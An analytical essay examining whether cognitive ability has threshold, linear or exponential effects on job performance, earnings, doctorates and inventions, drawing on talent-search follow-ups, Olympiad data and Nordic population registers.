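Researchers correct the observed correlation in two ways. The first correction allows for unreliable ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker and random error in their ratings weakens the correlation. The second, which is the one in dispute, allows for range restriction. To make it, researchers have to know how much narrower the spread of scores is among the people in the study than among all applicants.

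HumRRO, a research organisation whose board Sackett chairs, explains his objection. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires partly on the results and later measures how the new staff perform. In a concurrent study, the employer tests existing staff, whom it didn't choose by that test. Earlier meta-analyses estimated range restriction from predictive studies and applied the same correction to both kinds. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the flaws as previously unnoticed and say that fixing them often changes the estimates considerably. In the revised ranking HumRRO reports, structured interviews come first, with a validity of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for cognitive ability.

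The formula for the correction shows how much depends on the assumed restriction. If the observed correlation is r, and the applicants' scores are U times as spread out as the employees', the corrected correlation is

U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)).

A correlation of 0.22 among employees stays at 0.22 after correction if their range of scores isn't restricted. It rises to 0.32 if employees' scores are two-thirds as spread out as applicants', and to 0.41 if they are half as spread out. These figures are illustrations, since the actual spread varies from job to job and often nobody recorded it.

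Critics, including Oh, Le and Roth (2023), have defended correcting concurrent studies too. An employer who has never used an ability test may still have hired on degrees, interviews or work samples, all of which correlate with ability, and may have dismissed workers who couldn't cope. The staff's scores would vary less than the applicants', and leaving out the correction would understate the test's validity. This objection is sound in principle, but it doesn't show that the old correction was the right size. Most likely, 0.22 is somewhat too low for unselected applicants and 0.51 is too high.

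A lower validity makes curvature harder to detect, because a squared term usually adds a fixed fraction of what the straight line explains, but it doesn't favour one shape over another. It also fits badly with the strongest version of the exponential view, in which ability dominates output in ordinary jobs. But the average covers many kinds of work, and the true validity seems to vary between settings. In the 2023 meta-analysis, the SD of that variation is 0.11, so validities of 0.1 in one setting and 0.3 in another would be unsurprising.

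### Differences within the top 1 percent

To test for a threshold well above IQ 120, researchers have to find large numbers of very able people and measure differences in ability among them. An early attempt, by Hollingworth and Cobb in 1928, followed two groups of eight-year-olds for three years, one with IQs close to 145 and the other close to 165. Lubinski (2025) reports in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* that the higher group learned more in reading, arithmetic, science and other subjects, even though some of its members ran out of questions on the final tests. This is direct evidence against a threshold at IQ 145 for school learning, but it doesn't show whether the advantage extends to adult achievement.

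The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) extends the comparison into adult life. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Talent searches invited pupils who had scored in the top few percent on routine school tests to take the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at about 12 or 13. Nearly all these children would get top marks on an ordinary test for 13-year-olds, but the SAT is designed for pupils about four years older, so their scores on it vary widely.

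In an early study described in Benbow and Lubinski (1993), Benbow divided about 2,000 children in the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning into quarters by SAT score. She compared the mathematics and science records of the top and bottom quarters up to ten years later. Lubinski and Benbow report a longer comparison of more than 2,300 participants, also in the top 1 percent, whom the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) followed for over 25 years. It covered doctorates, scientific and literary publications, patents, and incomes in the top 5 percent. The bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which about 1 percent of people hold a patent and under 2 percent have a doctorate, and the top quarter did better still.

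This contradicts the threshold hypothesis in its usual form. If ability made no difference above IQ 120, the quarters should have done equally well, since all of them were far above that level.

Rare achievements rise steeply with ability even under a linear relation, so the top quarter's lead over the bottom quarter is not evidence of an exponential effect. In a representative sample of the top 1 percent, the top quarter would average about 3.1 SDs above the population mean and the bottom quarter about 2.4, a gap of 11 IQ points. If 1 percent of the population reach an outcome and it correlates 0.5 with ability, a linear relation predicts that 19 percent of the top quarter and 9 percent of the bottom quarter will reach it. At a correlation of 0.3, the figures are about 7 and 4.5 percent. The lead would support a convex relation only if it exceeded what the correlation in the whole population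 predicts, and a study confined to the top 1 percent cannot estimate that correlation.

Lubinski and Benbow say that over a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent. This is true if ability is measured in IQ points rather than ranks, and if the scale runs from, say, 40 to 200, with the top 1 percent starting near 137. They are right that a single label such as "gifted" hides large differences.

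High scorers' admission to better universities, with their reputation and contacts, is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Lubinski and Benbow cite a 2008 study by Park and colleagues that still found similar differences within the top 1 percent after controlling for level of education and the calibre of the university. But children who scored above the high-school average in the talent searches were also invited to residential summer courses. This teaching, or the encouragement that came with it, could account for some of the later difference between high and low scorers.

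These scores measure specific abilities as well as g. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, conclude that a person's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicts the field. In a group of 563 SMPY participants, 160 had a publication or patent by the age of 48. Lubinski and Benbow report that mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 percent of the variance in which kind of publication or patent these participants produced, and spatial ability added another 7.5 percent. So part of what looks like a benefit of general ability could be a benefit of having the specific ability that a field requires.

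### The top 1 in 10,000

Lubinski and colleagues studied 320 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth who, before age 13, had scored at least 700 on the math section of the SAT or 630 on the verbal section. About one child in 10,000 reaches each of these scores. Ninety-three percent of the women and 80 percent of the men answered a questionnaire at age 23.

The researchers estimated that these participants had an average IQ of 186. They took an SAT total of 800 as the cut-off for the top 1 percent, counted each further 141 points as one SD of general intelligence, and set one SD equal to 16 IQ points. This estimate is hard to reconcile with IQ as a rank, because on a normal distribution only about one person in 26 million scores 186 or more on that scale, and the United States did not have nearly enough 12-year-olds to include hundreds with such scores. A more cautious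 description comes from 108 participants who took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices at about 13. They solved 29 of the 36 puzzles on average, about 1.2 SDs above the average of a group of undergraduates.

The study's best-known finding is that participants pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate, counting those who only planned to get one. At age 23, 56 percent planned to get a doctorate and 12 percent had one. In a later follow-up, 44 percent had one, more than 20 times the rate in the general population.

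*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) traced an independent sample of 259 people from Duke University's Talent Identification Program who had met the same standard as children, and recorded what they had done by age 40. The table compares some of these results with those for SMPY, using figures that Lubinski and Benbow reproduce.

| Accomplishment | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
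|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-10 university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

The two groups had broadly similar results, so the SMPY results are unlikely to be a fluke. But the groups differ by up to 15 percentage points on the same outcome at the same level of ability, so small differences between ability levels should be interpreted with caution. For example, only about 24 people in one group and 11 in the other had tenure at a research-intensive university.

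Participants in the top 1 in 10,000 seem to have achieved more than the rest of the top 1 percent, but not by a huge factor. In SMPY's first two cohorts, which covered the whole top 1 percent, 28 percent of men and 24 percent of women earned doctorates. A linear relation with a correlation of 0.5 would predict doctorates for about 20 percent of the top 1 percent and 47 percent of the top 1 in 10,000, so the observed rise is less steep than a linear relation would predict.

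The gap in tenure rates is even smaller. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1 percent of participants in two broader cohorts had tenure at a major research university four decades later. The rate in Duke's far more select group was 4.3 percent. Duke's participants were about ten years younger, and the two studies may have classified universities differently, so the similar rates are not strong evidence of a plateau. They do count against the idea that each step in ability multiplies the chance of an academic career by a large factor.

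Doctorates and professorships are also poor measures of how much a person produces. A mediocre thesis and a brilliant one both count as one doctorate, and the table counts a Duke participant with 43 patents the same as someone with one. Counts of yes-or-no achievements can refute a threshold effect, but they leave out most of the differences among successful people that would reveal an exponential effect.

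### Volunteers, opportunity and early scores

Children entered the talent searches because they, their parents or their teachers wanted them to, so they probably had more ambition and more help than equally able children who stayed away. Comparisons with the general population therefore overstate the effect of ability. This bias is smaller in comparisons between quarters of the same group, because children in all four quarters had volunteered. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that findings within the top 1 percent hold in random samples as well as in volunteer ones.

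*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 talent-search participants whose childhood scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups had achieved similar success, including in winning top academic posts. A test taken before age 13 therefore identified future high achievers about as well as admission to an elite graduate programme did roughly ten years later. The graduate students probably had less extreme ability on average but more commitment to research, so their similar success gives some idea of how much ambition matters.

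Opportunity can matter more than ability. In Lewis Terman's study of gifted Californian children, which began in the 1920s, 27 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women earned doctorates. In a similarly able group from a national American study of 1960, 30 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women did. Among the women in SMPY's first two cohorts, recruited in the 1970s, the figure was 24 percent. Doctorates became about five times as common among very able women in little more than a decade, with no comparable change in their ability.

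Childhood scores are also unstable. Suppose scores at 13 correlate at 0.8 with scores in adulthood. Children in the top 1 percent, with an average IQ of 140, would then average 132 as adults, and fewer than four in ten of them would still be in the top 1 percent. The gap between the top and bottom quarters of this group would shrink from 11 points to 9. Studies that rely on early scores would understate how strongly adult ability is related to achievement. A sharp threshold in the effect of adult ability would also look like a gentle bend when plotted against childhood scores.

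### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied a group with even higher ability in one field, contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country enters up to six school pupils in this yearly contest, and they attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule matched all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 to records of mathematics doctorates, publications and prizes. Everyone in the sample had already passed a national selection, so a "good enough" theory of mathematical talent would predict little relation between the score and later work.

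People with more points were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, especially from a leading department, and they published more and were cited more. The pattern was similar but less clear for invitations to speak at the field's main congress and for Fields Medals, its most famous prize. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the top ten mathematics departments. But that comparison rests on few people, because only about nine participants, or about 0.2 percent, won a Fields Medal.

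Agarwal and Gaule plotted the logarithms of publications and citations against contest points and drew a straight line through the averages, which means that output rises exponentially with points. But only about 22 percent of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics. High scorers more often became mathematicians, which raises their average, and they may also have published more once they did. If scores affected only the choice of career, average publications would still rise with scores, even though differences in ability made no working mathematician more productive than another.

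Points on the hardest problems were particularly good predictors. This fits the hypothesis that the advantage of ability grows with the amount of search a problem requires. A simpler explanation may be that most strong contestants solve the easy problems, so only the hard ones can separate them.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the comparison to 126 scientific awards between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists at the mathematical olympiad won one, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. Gold medallists were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to win as silver medallists. A difference that large among people who are already exceptional is hard to reconcile with a threshold, but a linear relation between talent and achievement could produce it.

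Agarwal and Gaule use olympiad scores to measure "talent", meaning a teenager's capacity to solve problems, whether it comes from innate ability, practice or both. The scores are therefore not equivalent to IQ scores. The contest also differs from research because every problem has a known solution and contestants have only hours to find it. Participants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than people with the same score from rich countries. This suggests that even at this level, how much people discover depends heavily on their circumstances as well as their ability.

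### Whether creativity has a threshold

A separate version of the threshold hypothesis holds that intelligence is necessary for creativity up to about IQ 120, but above that level other qualities, such as openness to new experience, determine who is creative. Researchers have tested it mainly with divergent-thinking tests, which ask people, for example, to list as many unusual uses for a brick as they can.

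Kim (2005) pooled 21 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between IQ and creativity test scores, with no sign that it was weaker above an IQ of 120 than below. Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) found some support for a threshold when they tested 297 people and used a statistical procedure to find the IQ at which the relation changed. The threshold was about 85 for the number of ideas, about 100 for having two original ideas, and about 120 for a stricter measure that required many original ideas. They found no threshold for actual creative achievements.

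The bend moves from IQ 85 to 120 as the standard rises, which suggests that it reflects the difficulty of the task more than a fixed limit on what intelligence can do. Nearly everyone of moderate ability can think of two original uses for a brick, so there is little room for people of higher ability to do better. A representative sample of 297 people would also include only about 27 with IQs above 120, too few to establish the shape of the relation in that range.

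The patents and publications in SMPY are more demanding creative achievements, and they kept becoming more common as ability rose well above 120. The two sets of results are compatible if ability stops helping on short tests of originality but continues to help people finish and publish original work. Besides having an original idea, a person seeking a patent has to understand a technical field, recognize that the idea is new and make it work. Ability could help with each of these three tasks.

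## Population registers of earnings and inventions

For decades Sweden, Finland and Norway tested nearly every young man for military service, and their tax registers record the same men's later earnings. Unlike the children in the talent searches, these men did not volunteer, and the data cover hundreds of thousands of them across all levels of ability and pay. The data include almost no women. Two research teams used such records to study how able top earners are and reached different conclusions.

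Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's cognitive test. Average ability rose strongly with wages over most of the range. Above 60,000 euros a year it stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, or IQ 115, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Yet the top 1 percent earned twice the average wage of the top 2–3 percent, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Ability also levelled off, though less clearly, among the most prestigious occupations.

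*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) analysed over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found no plateau in average ability at high earnings. The top 1 percent of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, and average ability rose fastest near the top of the earnings distribution. Men with the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *IQ matters more at the very top* links this finding to the claim that top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. An average of +1 SD is too low to fit that claim. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary note on the Finnish records, reports that the middle half of the top 1 percent spanned 0.9 SD. If their average is near IQ 115, roughly a quarter of them are below 108.

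The table compares the Swedish records with the Finnish ones that Terviö used.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a full earnings history | 59,387 | 336,000 |
| Time of the test | before service | first weeks of service |
| Share of men with a score | 94% | 80% |
| Earnings, averaged over ages 35–45 | wages | wages and business income |
| Ability of the top 1% of earners | slightly below the next group | highest of all |

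Chance could account for part of the small dip in ability among Sweden's top earners, but not for the absence of a rise like Finland's. The top 1 percent in Sweden is about 590 men, enough to estimate their average ability to within about one IQ point. In Finland, average ability is roughly seven points higher in the top earnings percentile than in the 90th.

The Finnish and Norwegian curves are not evidence that ability has growing effects, because even a linear relation steepens at the top when plotted against earnings percentiles. In Terviö's figures, men at the 80th, 90th and top earnings percentiles have average ability at about the 60th, 68th and 80th percentiles. A linear relation with a correlation of 0.42 would give 60, 65 and 80. The Finnish data depart from a linear relation mainly in the lower half, where average ability hardly changes until about the 40th earnings percentile.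 The Swedish plateau, by contrast, departs from linearity even more than it appears to.

### Ability given earnings and earnings given ability

Both teams' best-known charts group men by earnings and show each group's average ability. Such a chart is useful for deciding how much to trust a rich man's judgement. To find out how extra ability affects earnings, we have to group men by ability and compare each group's average pay. The two kinds of chart can have different shapes, as an invented population of 10,000 men illustrates.

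| Ability | Men | Earn 30,000 | Earn 60,000 | Earn 120,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 8,000 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 32,400 |
| IQ 115 | 1,800 | 76% | 20% | 4% | 39,600 |
| IQ 130 | 200 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 54,000 |

Men who earn 60,000 and men who earn 120,000 both have an average IQ of about 110, so average ability plateaus at high earnings. This happens because ability helps men get beyond 30,000, but one in six of those who do reaches the top, whatever his ability. Even so, a man with an IQ of 130 is ten times as likely to earn 120,000 as a man with an IQ of 100, and average pay rises faster from IQ 115 to 130 than from 100 to 115.

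Conversely, average ability could keep rising with earnings even if pay stopped rising with ability above IQ 120. Men below that level would still become rarer at each higher level of pay, which would raise the average.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu that shows how average ability could even fall at the top. Simulated people go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people do very well, but they are rare, and luck can't improve their results much. Moderately skilled people are common, and a run of early luck carries a few of them to the highest scores. The group with extreme success therefore has lower average skill than the group just below it, even though more skill always improves a person's prospects.

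Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* makes the same distinction between the two charts, but argues that the Swedish plateau still suggests diminishing returns, since top earners would have a higher average ability if ability above IQ 115 brought a large benefit. This is partly right, because the plateau does show a limit to how much ability can help a well-paid man become a very well-paid one. But it doesn't show that a man at IQ 130 earns no more on average than a man at 115.

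Terviö also plotted Finnish earnings by ability. Average earnings rank rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores, and slightly faster above that. Average earnings in euros curved upwards more, as expected when a few people earn far more than the rest.

### Why the Swedish results differ

Terviö used the Finnish data to test several explanations for the Swedish plateau. If changing a feature of the data does not alter the Finnish curve, that feature is less likely to have caused the plateau, but a direct test would need the Swedish records.

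The Swedish army reports ability on a nine-point scale, and the top category includes everyone above about IQ 126. Norway's army also uses a nine-point scale (*Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*). Terviö drew the Finnish curve with both nine-point scores and much finer ones, and the shape barely changed. Coarse scores therefore seem unlikely to explain the curve's shape, but they do prevent anyone from using the nine-point records to compare men at IQ 130 and 150.

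Missing test scores cannot explain the steep Finnish curve either. About 15 percent of high-earning Finns have no score, mostly because they chose civilian service or had a medical exemption. The average for the top 1 percent of earners would fall from the 80th ability percentile to the 68th, the average at the 90th earnings percentile, only if every man without a score had ranked last in the country.

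The selection of the Swedish sample is harder to dismiss. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023) reproduces the paper's account of how the men were selected. About 670,000 men joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003. Keuschnigg and colleagues kept only the one in eleven who was born in Sweden, had taken a compulsory test and had 11 years of data centred on about age 40. Terviö's strictest sample also required 11 years of earnings, which made little difference. But he did not restrict when the men started work, and his sample is more than five times as large, from a country with roughly half Sweden's population.

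That restriction could matter. A man who turned 40 in 2000 and started work at 22 started in 1982, too early for the Swedish sample. Men his age in the sample must have started late, perhaps after long studies. Late starters may include many able men in professions with moderate top salaries and few who spent twenty years being promoted until they ran a company. This is speculation, but researchers with access to the Swedish registers could check it by adding the men who started earlier.

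Persistent Ruminator favors career stage as the explanation. In separate Swedish charts for the 2nd, 10th and 20th years of work, ability looks flattest among top earners in year 10 and still seems to rise in year 20. The blogger concludes that very high ability pays off only late in a career. But both main analyses used earnings at ages 35 to 45, and the Finnish curve kept its shape when Terviö narrowed the window to 35 to 40. Career stage could still matter if the Swedes had started work later and so had less experience at the same age.

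The definition of income also differs. Terviö left out business income, to match the Swedish wage data more closely, and again found little change. Neither study counted income from capital, which may matter more. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, linked the test scores of over a million Swedish men to their tax records. One extra SD of ability went with about 20 percent more labour earnings but 60 percent more capital income. They note that able people tend to shift income from labour to capital, which Sweden taxes at a flat rate. If the most able business owners pay themselves in dividends, they drop out of the top of the wage distribution, leaving less able men there. Bastani and colleagues did not test whether this causes the plateau. Finnish tax law also favours shifting income this way, so the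 practice would have to be much more common in Sweden to explain the difference.

Statistics Finland top-codes wages by giving everyone in the top 1 percent the median wage of that group. This blurs the ranking among the highest earners, so if it affects the Finnish curve at all, it should flatten it rather than make it steeper. It also hides what happens within the top 1 percent.

Terviö also suggests that Swedish men who later became top earners may have made less effort on the test, which Swedes took before military service and Finns took after service had begun. He has no data on effort, and the explanation would have to account for lower scores among the top tenth of earners without affecting anyone else's. He can think of no economic mechanism that would make the two countries so different, and calls the discrepancy a mystery.

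Bratsberg and colleagues published their results in the *European Sociological Review*, which had also published the Swedish study, and released replication materials. Norway's results match Finland's, so Sweden is the exception among three similar countries, and its sample is by far the smallest. The more likely general pattern is that average ability keeps rising with earnings to the top 1 percent, though only to a moderate level.

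### Ability, job complexity and pay

Abler people earn more partly because they get into different occupations. Ganzach, Gotlibobski and colleagues (2013), in *General Mental Ability and pay*, tried to separate this from the effect of ability within an occupation. They used 4,591 full-time workers from a national American survey of people born between 1957 and 1964. Observers had rated each occupation's complexity by, for example, how abstract the work is and how much preparation it needs. With ability G and complexity C both in SDs from the average, the best-fitting equation was

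log(hourly pay) = constant + 0.146 G + 0.151 C + 0.052 G × C − 0.031 G² − 0.029 C².

The negative G² term means that pay is concave in ability at a given job complexity. In a job of average complexity, the first SD above average ability adds about 12 percent to pay and the second about 5 percent. The positive G × C term means that ability is worth more in complex jobs. In a job one SD above average complexity, the same two steps add 18 and 11 percent.

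When Ganzach and colleagues left out the G × C term, the curvature shrank by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. More able people tend to work in more complex jobs, where ability pays better, and this nearly cancels the diminishing returns within a job. Across the whole labour market, log pay therefore rises almost linearly with ability, and each SD of ability adds a similar percentage to pay. By the definition used here, ability has a weak exponential effect on pay in dollars.

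Ganzach and colleagues attribute the concave part of the curve to a cutoff above which ability adds nothing to performance. Their equation cannot show a cutoff, because a squared term bends the curve smoothly at every level. Taken literally, the equation implies that pay in an average job falls once ability passes about +2.4 SD. They also excluded anyone more than 2.5 SDs from the average on any measure, which removed both the brightest workers and the best paid. They checked whether fixed pay bands had put a ceiling on the earnings of able workers and found no sign of one.

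In Coward and Sackett's 174 studies of employees, the squared term was rarely significant, but it was negative more often than positive. Performance within a job may therefore also be slightly concave in ability, though low ceilings on supervisors' rating forms would produce the same pattern. The larger benefit of ability in complex jobs fits the hypothesis that ability matters more when a task requires more search. But the complexity ratings also cover education and verbal skill, so they are a rough measure of search at best.

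### Pay as a measure of output

Ganzach and colleagues treat pay as a measure of performance. They argue that workers paid less than their work is worth will find employers who pay more, and that overpaid workers will eventually lose their jobs. Swedish finance is a counterexample. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in the sector had risen sharply with no evidence that its workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top. Pay can also differ far more than output in markets where the best performer takes most of the sales. A scientist may receive an ordinary salary for a discovery worth billions to others.

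Schooling accounts for much of the link between ability and pay. In the Swedish data of Bastani and colleagues, one SD of ability is associated with an increase of 0.183 in log earnings. The figure is 0.081 among men with the same education, and 0.029 among men with the same education and occupation. It isn't obvious which figure to use. Adjusting for education removes part of the effect of ability if ability raises pay by helping people through university. But not adjusting for it overstates the effect of ability if teachers and parents push some children further than their ability alone would take them.

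Comparing brothers removes some of the influence of family. It lowered the figure for earnings from 0.183 to 0.142 and the figure for capital income from 0.576 to 0.335, so family background matters more for capital income. Brothers still differ in many ways besides intelligence, including persistence and social skills. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2009) found that army psychologists' ratings of such non-cognitive traits predicted Swedish men's success at work much better than cognitive ability did, and that men with very low earnings or long unemployment lacked these traits rather than cognitive ability. In Finland, the average non-cognitive score rises with earnings in almost the same way as the cognitive score, right up to the top 1 percent.

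Keuschnigg and colleagues concluded that family resources or luck probably drive extreme success more than ability does, as Fortune (2023) reports. The plateau alone cannot establish this, because it shows only that cognitive scores do not separate the best-paid men from the merely well-paid. Luck and family could explain that difference in pay, but so could ambition, leadership or a willingness to work long hours. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges that the study does not settle how other forms of ability relate to top wages.

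### Finnish inventors

Patents measure intellectual output more directly than pay does. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) matched 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981 to European patent records and found 9,844 inventors. For men born in the later years, they also had scores on the army's visuospatial test, a set of pattern puzzles like Raven's. Terviö reports that about 7 percent of the men with the highest score were inventors, compared with under 1 percent of those below the median, and that the share rose with the score across the whole range.

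If ability stopped mattering above IQ 120, the share of men who invent would have stopped rising well before the highest score. The rise is steep, but a linear relation would also produce a steep rise for such a rare outcome. About 1.2 percent of Finnish men are inventors. If men with the top score average +2.5 SD, a correlation of 0.35 between ability and inventiveness predicts that 7 percent of them will hold a patent, compared with 0.8 percent of men of average ability. Like the yes-or-no counts in the talent-search studies, this count of inventors could miss an exponential effect on the amount or value of what people invent.

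Ability seems to matter more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), Aghion and colleagues had earlier found that IQ accounted for 66 percent of the variation their model could explain in who became an inventor, and parental education for 16 percent. Parental education was the main factor for doctors (40 percent) and lawyers (53 percent). These percentages leave out whatever the model could not explain, which may be most of what determines who invents.

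Parents still make a large difference. Six percent of Finns in the later study had a parent with a master's degree, but 19 percent of male inventors and 24 percent of female inventors did. Such parents might pass on ability, so Aghion and colleagues looked for differences in parental education unrelated to ability. They used the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19, which fell sharply for some families when new universities opened. Among families where this distance determined whether a parent got a master's degree, the degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 3 to 5 percentage points, several times the average rate of 0.67 percent. The results were similar among the men with IQ scores.

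The effect of parental education became much weaker after Finland replaced its selective schools with comprehensive ones in the 1970s. How often people with a given level of ability invent something therefore depends partly on the school system, and the curve relating test scores to invention could be steeper or flatter in another country or generation.

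## Claims that ability has exponential effects

The strongest case for an exponential effect starts from how work gets done. The physicist William Shockley counted the publications of people in research laboratories and found, in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), that some produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or how many words they can speak per minute. If abilities differ modestly and output differs fifty-fold, something must magnify the differences. The usual explanations are skills whose effects multiply, long chains of steps, competition and teamwork.

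People who cite figures like Shockley's often fail to distinguish three claims: that output is very unequal, that ability causes the inequality, and that each added step of ability multiplies output. Output can be very unequal because of luck or opportunity. Even where ability causes much of the inequality, its own effect on output can be linear.

### Skills that multiply

Shockley treated publishing a paper as clearing eight hurdles, which the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, benefiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If a person's rate of publishing is proportional to the product of their abilities at the eight hurdles, someone who is 50 percent better at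 each one publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

The same model explains why output is unequal across a whole laboratory. A product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal, because its logarithm is a sum and so roughly follows a bell curve. When output is distributed this way, most people fall below the average and a few are far above it.

The lognormal model fits real laboratories imperfectly. Zener's *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) notes that in a typical distribution like Shockley's, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. A lognormal curve gives everyone some output, so it can only describe people's underlying publication rates, and chance determines whether a slow researcher publishes no papers or one in that time.

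The figure of 26 applies to a person who is better at everything, and such people are rare if the eight skills are independent. Suppose that being one SD above average at a skill makes a person 50 percent better at it. Someone one SD above average at all eight would then outproduce all but about one researcher in 430. Someone one SD above average in total output would publish only about three times as much as the typical researcher.

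General ability could make all-round excellence more common by raising every skill at once. If g alone made the eight skills correlate at 0.3, each SD of g would multiply output by about six, a large exponential effect. But g would then correlate at about 0.88 with the logarithm of output, far above any validity coefficient researchers have found for job performance. Several of Shockley's hurdles, such as submitting the paper and persisting after criticism, probably depend much more on temperament than on g.

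When achievement is the product of several factors, the effect of ability isn't exponential if ability affects only one of them. Jensen (1996), in *Giftedness and Genius*, argues that exceptional achievement is a multiplicative function of several normally distributed traits, which gives it a skewed distribution. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about whether complexity theory limits AI, gives the example of scientific output as motivation times intelligence times creativity. In that formula, doubling intelligence doubles output. Output rises faster with intelligence for a motivated and creative person than for others, but the increase is linear for everyone. The other factors don't have to be traits. A commenter on *Normal density is not fractal* (2012) points out that multiplying normally distributed ability by normally distributed opportunity also gives a skewed distribution.

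Suppose, as an intermediate case, that each SD of ability adds 10 percent of the average level to all eight factors. People at +1, +2 and +3 SD would produce 2.1, 4.3 and 8.2 times as much as the average person. The successive steps multiply output by 2.14, 2.01 and 1.90, so the curve is nearly exponential over the range where most people are. The multiplication argument therefore depends on how many of the factors ability improves, and by how much.

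Shockley's second explanation, according to the blog post on his paper, was that thinking power itself might be lognormal because associations between ideas multiply. A person who can hold five ideas in mind at once has 32 subsets of them to consider, and a person who can hold six has 64. This would make ability itself exponential in a natural unit, the number of ideas a person can hold in mind. But most combinations of ideas are worthless, so a person who could generate twice as many would gain little without a way to pick out the good ones.

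Some features of real work weaken this multiplicative effect. Researchers collaborate, so a poor writer with good ideas can find a co-author instead of failing at the fifth stage. *Leaky Pipelines*, a collection of notes on multi-step processes, acknowledges that once several stages have improved, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. Also, while the chances of success at each stage multiply, the times the stages take add up, so extra ability has diminishing returns on speed. If thinking takes half the time of a project and experiments take the other half, a researcher who thinks infinitely fast finishes only twice as many projects.

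### Long chains of steps

Many tasks fail if any step fails. The blog The Incidental Economist explains that if the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. The table compares a worker who gets each step right 95 percent of the time with one at 90 percent.

| Steps | Worker at 95% | Worker at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
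| 1 | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 15 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.003% | 223 |

The ratio in the last column grows exponentially with the length of the chain, but that doesn't mean it grows exponentially with ability. To see the effect of ability, we have to compare workers of different ability on a chain of fixed length. Suppose each added unit of ability halves the error rate. On a twenty-step task, cutting errors from 20 to 10 percent multiplies the chance of success by about ten. The next three halvings multiply it by 2.9, 1.7 and 1.3. Added ability therefore helps most when a worker nearly always fails, and each further unit multiplies the chance of success by less.

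The size of the advantage also depends on how we measure it. The worker who succeeds at 95 percent of steps can complete a chain of about 13 steps half the time, while the worker who succeeds at 90 percent can complete a chain of between 6 and 7. By this measure the better worker is about twice as good, but is 223 times as likely to complete a hundred-step task.

Checking can remove most of the advantage. If both workers can tell whether a step has failed and repeat it once, their success rates per step rise to 99.75 and 99 percent. They then complete 100 steps 78 and 37 percent of the time, and the ratio between them falls from 223 to about 2. The argument from long chains is therefore strongest for work where mistakes stay hidden until the end, such as a long proof that nobody checks line by line.

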